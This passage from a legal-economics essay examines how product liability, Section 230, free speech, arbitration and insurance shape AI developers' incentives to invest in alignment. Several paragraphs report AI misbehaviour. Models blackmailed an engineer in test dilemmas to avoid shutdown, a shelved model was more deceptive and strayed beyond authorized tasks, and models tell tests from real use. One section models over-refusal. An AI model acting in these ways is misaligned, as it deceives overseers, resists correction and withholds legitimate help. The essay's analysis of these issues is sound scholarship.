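Developers can also argue that the user's decision to die was the legal cause of the death. Under a traditional rule, suicide is a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between someone's earlier carelessness and the death. For example, a driver who injures a pedestrian may not be liable if the pedestrian recovers and kills himself a year later. The rule is mainly an obstacle to negligence and defect claims, but a warranty claim for the death would face the same objection.

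Courts have long made exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant can be liable if the carelessness caused a mental condition in which the victim could not control the impulse to kill himself. Hospitals and jails can also be liable, because their duty to the people in their care includes preventing suicide. As with crimes, a suicide also doesn't break the chain of causation if the defendant should have guarded against it.

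The ChatGPT families can use each of these exceptions, but foreseeability is their best argument. Developers train their models to recognize suicidal users and direct them to help, so they would have difficulty arguing that a suicide was unforeseeable. An uncontrollable impulse is harder to prove because it requires medical evidence, and the person best able to describe the impulse is dead. The custody exception is also a poor fit because a chatbot has no custody of its users and cannot physically restrain them.

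A developer may object that a user's suicide was an independent decision, and the strength of that objection should depend on what the chatbot did. The objection is fair if the chatbot merely failed to notice despair in a request for help with homework. It is very weak if the chatbot explained a method or discouraged the user from telling his parents, because the chatbot then contributed to the decision.

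### Section 230 and other people's words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger recommends a lethal dose of a drug on a health forum, an injured reader can sue the stranger but usually not the forum.

The protection doesn't cover content that the company helped to create. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A chatbot's developer built the system that generated the father's dose, so the dose looks like the developer's own content. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond choosing or digesting other people's content, and so fall outside Section 230.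 His remark has no legal force, because the court decided the case on other grounds.

A developer could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompt determined the answer. *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) gives this argument some support. A Google search result had joined fragments of a web page, putting a man's name beside the words "indecency with a child". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only shown an automated excerpt of someone else's text.

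For Section 230 purposes, a chatbot that accurately quotes a medical website resembles a search result, but one that makes up a dose does not, because no website or user supplied the number. Character.AI is harder to classify than ChatGPT because users write the descriptions of many characters, though the company's model still writes the replies. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

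In the social media cases, claimants have avoided Section 230 by suing over design. The leading example, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), arose from the deaths of three young men whose car left the road at about 113 miles per hour, shortly after one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents said that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue because their claim was about Snap's own design and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

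Judges disagree about which platform features count as design rather than publishing. In the federal social media litigation, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, because these features control how the platforms publish users' posts. In *K.G.M.*, the Los Angeles judge let the jury consider endless feeds. This dispute matters less for an ordinary chatbot, because the developer is responsible for both the design and the text.

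Section 230 rarely blocks claims based on a promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee promised to have them removed. The Ninth Circuit held that she could not sue Yahoo for publishing the profiles but could sue over the broken promise. Section 230 would probably not protect a company that warrants its chatbot's medical answers from a claim for breach of that warranty, even if the answers came from other people's websites.

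### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The First Amendment limits liability for speech, even in lawsuits between private parties. After a 19-year-old shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, his parents sued the singer and his record company. A California appeals court rejected the suit in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), partly because the songs were protected expression. If a chatbot's answers have the same protection, many claims over what it wrote could fail for the same reason.

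Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia*. Conway allowed it to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were speech, and comparing the app to video games and other protected media did not do that. She left open the possibility that the company could explain it later, but the parties settled first.

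Critics think her standard was too strict. FIRE, a free speech group, supported the company's request for an early appeal. Readers have an interest in receiving information whether or not a person chose every word, and a state that could ban chatbots from discussing abortion or a politician's record would control what many people learn. Developers also choose, through training, how their models discuss such subjects, which resembles editing.

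The plaintiffs reply that the First Amendment protects human expression, and that nobody at the company decided to say anything to Sewell Setzer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt about whether a platform still expresses its own views when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

The critics have the better argument on whether the output can be speech, because a ban on chatbots criticizing the government would threaten free expression. But this does not decide a product liability case, since the law already holds authors liable for defamation and doctors liable for careless advice. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's highest court considered the case of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and advised people on how to hang themselves. It held that the state could not punish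 him for encouraging suicide but could punish him for assisting it, which can include giving instructions. If civil courts drew a similar distinction, the Raines' allegations about methods could proceed, though a claim that ChatGPT was merely too sympathetic might be harder to sustain.

The defense is also weak against claims about features that convey no message, such as a missing age check. It hardly affects warranty claims. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not excuse newspapers from a promise to keep a source's name secret, so a developer that promises accurate doses can't use the First Amendment to escape that promise either.

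A developer will find it hard to combine Section 230 with an editor's First Amendment defence, because Section 230 protects it only if the words are someone else's, and the First Amendment defence treats them as its own. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a 10-year-old girl had died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The Third Circuit reasoned that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations if they were its own expression. A developer can reduce the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did.

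### "The AI did it"

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to both warranty and product defect claims.

The law creates no new liability. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else, including the user. A pharmacy could argue that the daughter typed the wrong drug name, but not that its assistant chose the dose on its own.

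The difference is small in strict liability, where a defect is enough whether or not anyone chose the harmful answer. It could matter more in negligence, where a company might otherwise argue that it took reasonable care and the agent then acted independently. In *Nippon Life*, OpenAI instead denies that ChatGPT has any knowledge or intent, and does not blame an independent machine. Even in California, the law would probably not prevent that argument.

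### Arbitration

An arbitration clause leaves a claim intact but moves it from a judge and jury to a private arbitrator. OpenAI's consumer terms contain one that covers both warranty and defect claims. It also requires users to bring their claims individually, which hurts small claims most. A subscriber who lost $240 won't hire a lawyer to recover it, and the clause prevents a million such subscribers from joining in a $240 million class action.

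The Supreme Court upheld a similar clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. It ruled that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against class-action waivers in consumer contracts.

The arbitration clause is harder to enforce in the cases with the most serious injuries. The father never accepted OpenAI's terms, so he can normally sue in court. States disagree about whether a dead user's agreement binds his family. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, but companies may still try to enforce them. In September 2025 a mother told a Senate hearing that Character Technologies had forced her family into arbitration under terms her son supposedly accepted at 15, and that those terms limited the company's liability to $100.

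A company that works with the developer may not be able to rely on the developer's arbitration clause. A federal judge in California refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That case is about competition, not injuries, but a deployer sued over someone else's model might also be unable to force arbitration.

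### Federal efforts to override state law

Warranty and defect law are mostly state law, so Congress could override them for AI, but it has not. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a year of federal attempts to limit state AI laws, none of which had produced a statute by the end of November.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker version in May, before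 any court ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

These efforts target laws written for AI, not the ordinary rules on warranties and defective products. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is similar. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed it in June as a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve "generally applicable law", which should include warranty and defect claims. AB 316 is less clearly safe because it applies only to AI, but it imposes no duty in any of those areas.

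A state-law claim can fail even when a federal statute preserves state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 Accord was defective because it had no driver's airbag. Federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. The federal statute said that complying with a safety standard did not remove liability under common law, but the Supreme Court still held, 5–4, that her suit conflicted with the rules. If a federal agency lets AI developers choose among several safeguards, a developer could use *Geier* to argue that a jury may not penalize its choice.

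Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan now wants the federal law to leave in place state laws that protect people more. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws qualify. That test would be especially hard to apply to a jury verdict, because a jury can find a chatbot defective without specifying which safeguards the next chatbot must have.

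## Would liability reward investment in alignment?

A verdict that a chatbot is defective makes harm more expensive for its developer and leaves the developer to find the cheapest way to reduce it. Economists often defend liability for leaving that choice to the company, which usually knows more about its own product than a judge does. Whether the developer would spend the money on alignment depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for, and on whether courts and insurers can tell good alignment work from bad.

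### Three levels of care

In the standard model, from Shavell (2002), *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, a company chooses how much to spend on care so as to minimize that spending plus the damages it expects to pay. Society does best when spending on care plus the expected harm to everyone is as low as possible.

Suppose a chatbot causes $100 million of harm in an average year if its developer does nothing. For $20 million, the developer can add filters, age checks and crisis messages, which cut the harm to $50 million. For another $30 million, it can also do deeper alignment work on the model itself, which cuts the harm to $10 million. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars.

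| Developer's choice | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if it pays for half the harm | Developer's cost if it pays for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Safeguards | 20 | 50 | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Safeguards and alignment | 50 | 10 | 60 | 55 | 51 |

In this example, society does best when the developer spends $50 million on safeguards and alignment work. A developer that pays for all the harm faces the same total costs as society, so it makes the same choice. If it pays for only half the harm, it buys only the safeguards, and if it pays for a tenth, it buys neither. The safeguards are worth buying once the developer expects to pay for 40% of the harm, but the alignment work is worth buying only at 75%. When victims recover too little, the developer therefore cuts alignment work before it cuts safeguards.

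More care isn't always worth its cost. In Shavell's example, raising care from moderate to high costs 3 more but reduces expected harm by only 2, so moderate care is best.

AI developers will often pay for much less than all the harm their systems cause. The economic loss rule blocks most claims like the one over the tax penalty, arbitration discourages small claims, and many victims can't prove causation. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, adds that nobody sues over a loss smaller than the cost of suing, even if the company could have prevented it for almost nothing. He proposes raising damages to make up for the victims who never recover. If only half the harm leads to payment, he would have courts double the damages. American courts, however, normally award the victim's actual loss.

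Customers can also punish the maker of a dangerous product by paying less for it. That pressure does little for the father, who was not a customer, and it works only if subscribers know how often a chatbot gives bad advice.

The company that trains the model may also not be the one that pays for the harm it causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to AI supply chains and warns that any company that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, but they will pay more for a safer model, which gives the developer some reason to improve it. The developer may still invest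 too little because it captures only part of the value its safety work creates for the agencies.

Tsoy finds that making the developer liable leads to a similar result, since the developer can pass the cost on in its fees. Tsoy models everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that the agencies bear the cost of their accidents. A pharmacy that would go bankrupt before paying its victims has much less reason to pay extra for a safer AI model. In that case, it matters a great deal whether the developer is also liable.

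### What a court can see

Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the full $50 million of care in the example, the developer will spend it even if it expects to pay for only a little over 60% of the harm when found negligent, because it then owes nothing for the remaining $10 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would have to expect to pay for 75% of the harm before it spent the same amount.

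But negligence rewards only the care that a court can assess. In Shavell's example, a court can often establish how fast a driver was going but can hardly tell how often he looked in his rear-view mirror, so the threat of a negligence claim makes him slow down without making him check the mirror. Shavell lists research and development among the things courts have trouble including in the standard of care.

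Filters, age checks and crisis messages are like the driver's speed, because an expert can show a jury that they were missing and what they would have cost. Suppose the court can judge these safeguards but not the alignment work, and so requires only the safeguards, which cost $20 million. The developer then pays $20 million if it adds only the safeguards and $50 million if it also does the alignment work. It skips the alignment work, and the victims bear the remaining $50 million of harm. If strict liability made the developer pay for all the harm, it would do the alignment work, and no court would have to evaluate its training methods.

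For most AI claims, American product liability is less strict than Shavell's strict liability rule. Dickinson notes that "strict" liability for designs and warnings has moved toward negligence. A claimant who has to identify a reasonable alternative design will tend to pick one that a jury can understand. The EU's revised directive comes closer to Shavell's rule because the claimant can point to the chatbot's unsafe answers without proposing a better way to train it.

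Mukherjee and Chang are more optimistic about negligence. They would compare a developer's conduct with what a prudent expert would have done, using logs, risk assessments, training constraints and the robustness of safeguards as evidence. If courts became good at making this comparison, negligence law could reward much more than filters.

Even experts would find some of that evidence hard to interpret. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on documents the models had trained on earlier. An expert who compared only the fine-tuning would see no difference between them. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good test score may overstate how well a model behaves with customers.

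### Narrow fixes and broad ones

Even a developer that invests heavily in training may only teach its model to pass the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Anthropic, where some models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test. Misbehavior on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, misbehavior fell to about 3%. But training on look-alike cases did not improve the results of separate audits, and the researchers concluded that it would probably "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". This training also made the remaining problems harder to detect.

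The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face. The model improved as much on the test as it had before, with about one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest look-alike set, and it also did better on a separate assessment. Most of the experiments used older, mid-sized or small models and Anthropic's own tests, and the researchers don't fully understand why the method works.

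Like a test, a lawsuit concerns one failure that somebody has already found. After a suit over a model's conversations with a suicidal teenager, the developer can train the model on similar conversations until it handles them well. That might save lives, but the model could still persuade an adult to stop taking heart medication.

A developer's choice of fix therefore depends partly on how many kinds of harm lead to successful claims. Suppose a chatbot has ten kinds of failure, each causing $10 million of harm a year. A narrow fix costs $6 million and removes one kind. A general fix costs $20 million and prevents 80% of every kind. If only two kinds lead to successful lawsuits, two narrow fixes save the developer $8 million after costs, while the general fix loses it $4 million. If all ten do, ten narrow fixes save $40 million and the general fix saves $60 million. Broad liability can thus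 make general alignment work the more profitable choice without a court requiring it.

The advice conversations were a small dataset, so the larger expense was probably the research that discovered how useful they were. Anthropic published the method, and its rivals can now use it for free. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that developers invest too little in safety research because it has high upfront costs and benefits competitors. Liability leaves this problem mostly unsolved because it rewards a developer only for preventing its own accidents.

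### What changed after the lawsuits

Character Technologies and OpenAI both changed their products soon after families sued them. In October 2024, the week Megan Garcia sued, Character Technologies announced a pop-up directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide hotline. That December, after families in Texas sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers. On October 29, 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25.

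The company had other reasons for this last step. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, California had passed a law about them in October, and senators had just proposed barring minors from using them. In its announcement, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

The Raines sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. On September 29, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents set quiet hours, switch off ChatGPT's memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress in their child. Three weeks before the suit, OpenAI had already announced break reminders and work on detecting distress.

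In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had also retrained its default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from the retrained model than from GPT-4o. On an automated test of difficult conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% with the previous version of GPT-5 to 91%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they cover the model's answers, not deaths or injuries. Still, the retraining is the best evidence that litigation might affect how a developer trains its model and not only the controls around it.

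GPT-4o's retirement is harder to explain. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, three months after seven more lawsuits blamed it for deaths and delusions. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI had also removed it in August 2025, before the Raines sued, but restored it for paying customers within days because many of them complained. Customers had wanted the model that the plaintiffs call dangerous, so OpenAI faced market pressure to keep it and legal pressure to remove it.

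Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, after all these changes. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that ChatGPT steered him toward philosophy unprompted and persuaded him that life meant suffering and death would free him. If that is true, a hotline message triggered by talk of suicide would have come too late to address most of the problem. The case illustrates what a narrow fix can miss, though one case cannot show whether the new safeguards reduced deaths overall.

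Developers also hold back models without being sued over them. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A coding agent with those faults would often cause purely financial losses, which defect law mostly excludes. OpenAI's standards, reputation and customers are therefore more obvious explanations for the decision than the threat of damages, although the company was defending dozens of lawsuits at the time.

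Nobody can observe what these companies would have done if no one had sued, but the timing suggests that lawsuits sped up the age limits and parental controls. There is much weaker evidence that the lawsuits increased investment in alignment.

### Small planes, vaccines and implants

Older industries offer better data, though not much of it. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that for many widely sold products, liability adds little safety beyond what customers and regulators already demand. Its evidence comes mainly from studies of three industries.

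Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims and legal defense in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate had been falling for decades, and it fell more slowly after strict liability arrived. If liability made planes safer, the rate should have fallen faster as these costs rose. John Graham compared motor vehicle liability with deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found that liability had essentially no effect on deaths. Makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced an average of two suits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

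Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that a few studies with rough data can't show that liability doesn't work. They point out that Graham also examined particular car defects and concluded that liability had contributed to most of the safety improvements, sometimes by making them happen sooner. Lawsuits can also uncover dangers that reporters and regulators then pursue, so a study that treats lawsuits, press coverage and regulation as separate forces may underestimate the effect of liability. And customers can take years to learn about a danger. Defective Firestone tires probably killed several hundred people before the company recalled them.

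*A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), a rejoinder to critics, notes that those critics cite no study in which liability reduced accident rates. It also emphasizes that legal costs are about as large as the compensation victims receive, and compares product liability to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

Liability can also change how carefully users behave. A 1994 law freed makers of small planes from most product claims once a plane turned 18. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared planes on either side of that age and found that the end of liability reduced the chance of an accident by about 14%. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night and took more precautions. The result transfers poorly to chatbots, because the daughter could not inspect the model the way a pilot can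 inspect a plane.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Liability at the average level raised the ratio of product research spending to sales by 15%, but very high liability lowered it. This suggests that moderate liability leads companies to redesign their products while extreme liability discourages them from doing so, although research spending is not the same as safety.

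Galasso and Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), studied what happened after implant patients sued DuPont and other suppliers of materials. Patents for implants fell by about a third relative to those for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed. The suppliers could leave this tiny market, which hurt the implant makers who depended on them. A developer facing claims over medical advice could similarly forbid pharmacies to use its model, which would protect the developer without making the model safer.

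The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that if courts are harsher about unfamiliar risks, companies will have less reason to develop new products that may be safer overall but dangerous in unfamiliar ways. If an AI pharmacy assistant prevents a hundred ordinary mistakes but makes five strange ones, its developer could face five lawsuits and get no credit for the mistakes it prevented.

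The case for liability is stronger for chatbots than for small planes. American aviation authorities set detailed safety standards and investigate every civil crash, so lawsuits had little left to improve. No American agency sets comparable standards for a chatbot's advice. Chatbot makers do face strong pressure from customers and the press, but the argument over GPT-4o shows that customers may want a trait that endangers some of them.

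### Harms that no company could pay for

Liability has less effect when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million. It pays for a tenth of the harm, as in the last column of the first table, where the developer chose to do nothing.

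Trout finds little sign that the largest developers couldn't pay $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurers could cover. Inability to pay is therefore a problem for smaller developers and in enormous disasters. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that such disasters account for most of the expected harm from AI. He points out in an essay for Noema that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether the harm grows.

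He proposes making developers pay earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of harm too large for the company to pay for. In the example, that unpaid risk is $4.5 billion a year. If the same dangerous tendency leads to 50 lawsuits a year over smaller accidents, an extra $90 million in each would make the developer face the full cost.

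In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that under the proposal a developer could eliminate the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. The developer would escape the punitive damages, and everyone else would lose the warning that small accidents provide. Weil's formula would therefore give great weight to how closely preventing the small harm is tied to preventing the large one. A court would have to estimate that connection for a disaster that has never happened, and researchers disagree widely about how likely one is.

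American law is also an obstacle. Weil acknowledges that it greatly limits punitive damages and usually requires proof of negligence. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Weil's formula would set them at 90 times the compensation if the average victim in the example lost $1 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case. Both limits come from the Constitution, so a new statute might not remove them.

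Weil's plan combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk he was to give (Harvard College, 2026). *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that tort law should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. His case is strong for everyday injuries, because victims know when they are hurt and can bring the evidence to court. It is weaker for catastrophes, since, as Shavell notes, regulation can work even if a company could never pay for the harm, because regulators can act before anything happens.

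### Refusing too much

Liability can also make a developer too cautious, because users can sue over a wrong answer that injures them but rarely have a claim when they get no answer.

Suppose the developer in the first example considers a cheaper option, a filter that refuses every question about medicines. The filter costs $5 million and cuts the harm from $100 million to $20 million, but users lose $60 million worth of helpful answers. The total cost to society is $85 million, compared with $60 million for safeguards and alignment together. If the developer pays for all injuries but not for lost answers, the filter costs it only $25 million. It will choose the filter unless frustrated customers cost it more than $35 million in lost business.

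Uncertainty about the legal standard makes this worse, because a company that can't predict what a court will require may take extra care to avoid lawsuits. Tsoy's model leaves out this problem by assuming that more safety training never makes an AI system less useful.

Competition can correct some of the excessive refusals. If users leave a chatbot that refuses too much, its developer needs a model that can tell a nurse's routine question from a dangerous one, which a crude filter can't do. A developer that has to both avoid injuries and keep its customers has the strongest reason to pay for alignment. It has less reason to do so for groups that bring in little revenue, such as teenagers using a free service, because excluding them may be cheaper.

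### When safety research becomes evidence

Research that reveals a flaw can help people who sue over that flaw. Suppose a study costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that the developer can fix for $10 million, preventing $40 million of future damages. On average, the study is worth $14 million after its cost. But suppose the discovery would also help people already injured prove negligence, costing the developer another $30 million. The developer would then lose $1 million on average by running the study, and a company that considers only money would not run it.

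A developer that avoids obvious tests can still be liable for risks it should have discovered. The threat of liability is weaker for exploratory alignment research, because it is very hard for a claimant to prove that a reasonable company would have run an experiment nobody had thought of. Strict liability would reduce the incentive to avoid such research. If injured people can recover whether or not the company knew about the flaw, discovering it adds much less to the company's liability, except where punitive damages are possible.

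American evidence law protects repairs more than the research behind them. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which limits the use of later fixes as proof, covers only changes made after the claimant's own injury, so a fix made after one person's injury can be evidence in a case brought by someone injured later. Several federal appeals courts have also held that the rule does not cover a company's investigation of what went wrong. A developer could therefore keep its retrained model out of evidence but still have to hand over the study that led it to retrain.

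When a company studies whether its product causes harm, plaintiffs can use the results against it. Plaintiffs suing Meta are doing this with a study called "Project Mercury". According to court filings that Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious, then ended the project without publishing the results. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed.

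AI developers have kept publishing some uncomfortable findings despite litigation. While defending the Raines' suit, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Anthropic reported that gaps in its safety training were largely responsible for its models' blackmail. But outsiders don't know how many studies lawyers have advised against.

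Congress could protect some alignment research from use in lawsuits. It already bars the use of federal accident investigators' reports in lawsuits over plane crashes, and it protects some of the safety analysis that hospitals share. But a broad privilege for AI developers would keep the company's tests from people like the father. A narrower one could protect researchers' analysis and recommendations and still let claimants obtain the test results and the model.

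### What insurers will cover

Most companies insure against liability, so the price of insurance can matter more to them than the damages. If an insurer charges every developer the same premium, a developer saves nothing by doing alignment work. But if the insurer can observe how much care a developer takes, it can charge the developer in the first example $100 million, $50 million or $10 million, depending on that level of care. The developer then does the alignment work, as it would if it paid the victims itself.

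An insurer that can see the filters but can't judge the alignment work will charge $50 million to anyone with filters. The alignment work then costs the developer $30 million and saves it nothing. Insurers therefore face the same difficulty as courts but have more ways to deal with it. They can inspect a developer before selling it a policy, require outside audits, and refuse to renew. They can also make the developer pay the first part of every claim, which leaves it some reason to prevent accidents the insurer could not foresee.

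There is little public evidence that premiums track alignment today. Trout reports that very few existing policies mention AI risks. Brokers nonetheless expect ordinary policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, including those from made-up facts. While coverage is this general, a developer is unlikely to get much of a discount for having a well-aligned model. The performance guarantees that Munich Re backs come closer to rewarding alignment, but they reward accuracy on an agreed task rather than good behavior in general.

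Some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks instead of adjusting their prices. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. A month earlier, it reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is far below the $20 billion that Trout gives as the limit of commercial insurance.

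When an insurance policy excludes a harm, a rich developer has to pay the damages itself, so it has more reason to prevent the harm. A small pharmacy may go bankrupt instead, which leaves its patients without compensation and gives it little reason to spend more on a safer assistant.

Trout wants lawmakers to require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. A mutual would pay for any member's disaster, so it would have a reason that no single developer has to fund safety research that helps them all. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of AI insurance, though he says it did not fund his research. His plan would need the mutual to judge its members' alignment work accurately, but in October 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access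 to Anthropic's staff and systems, was not confident that its own methods would detect a rise in the risk from misaligned models.
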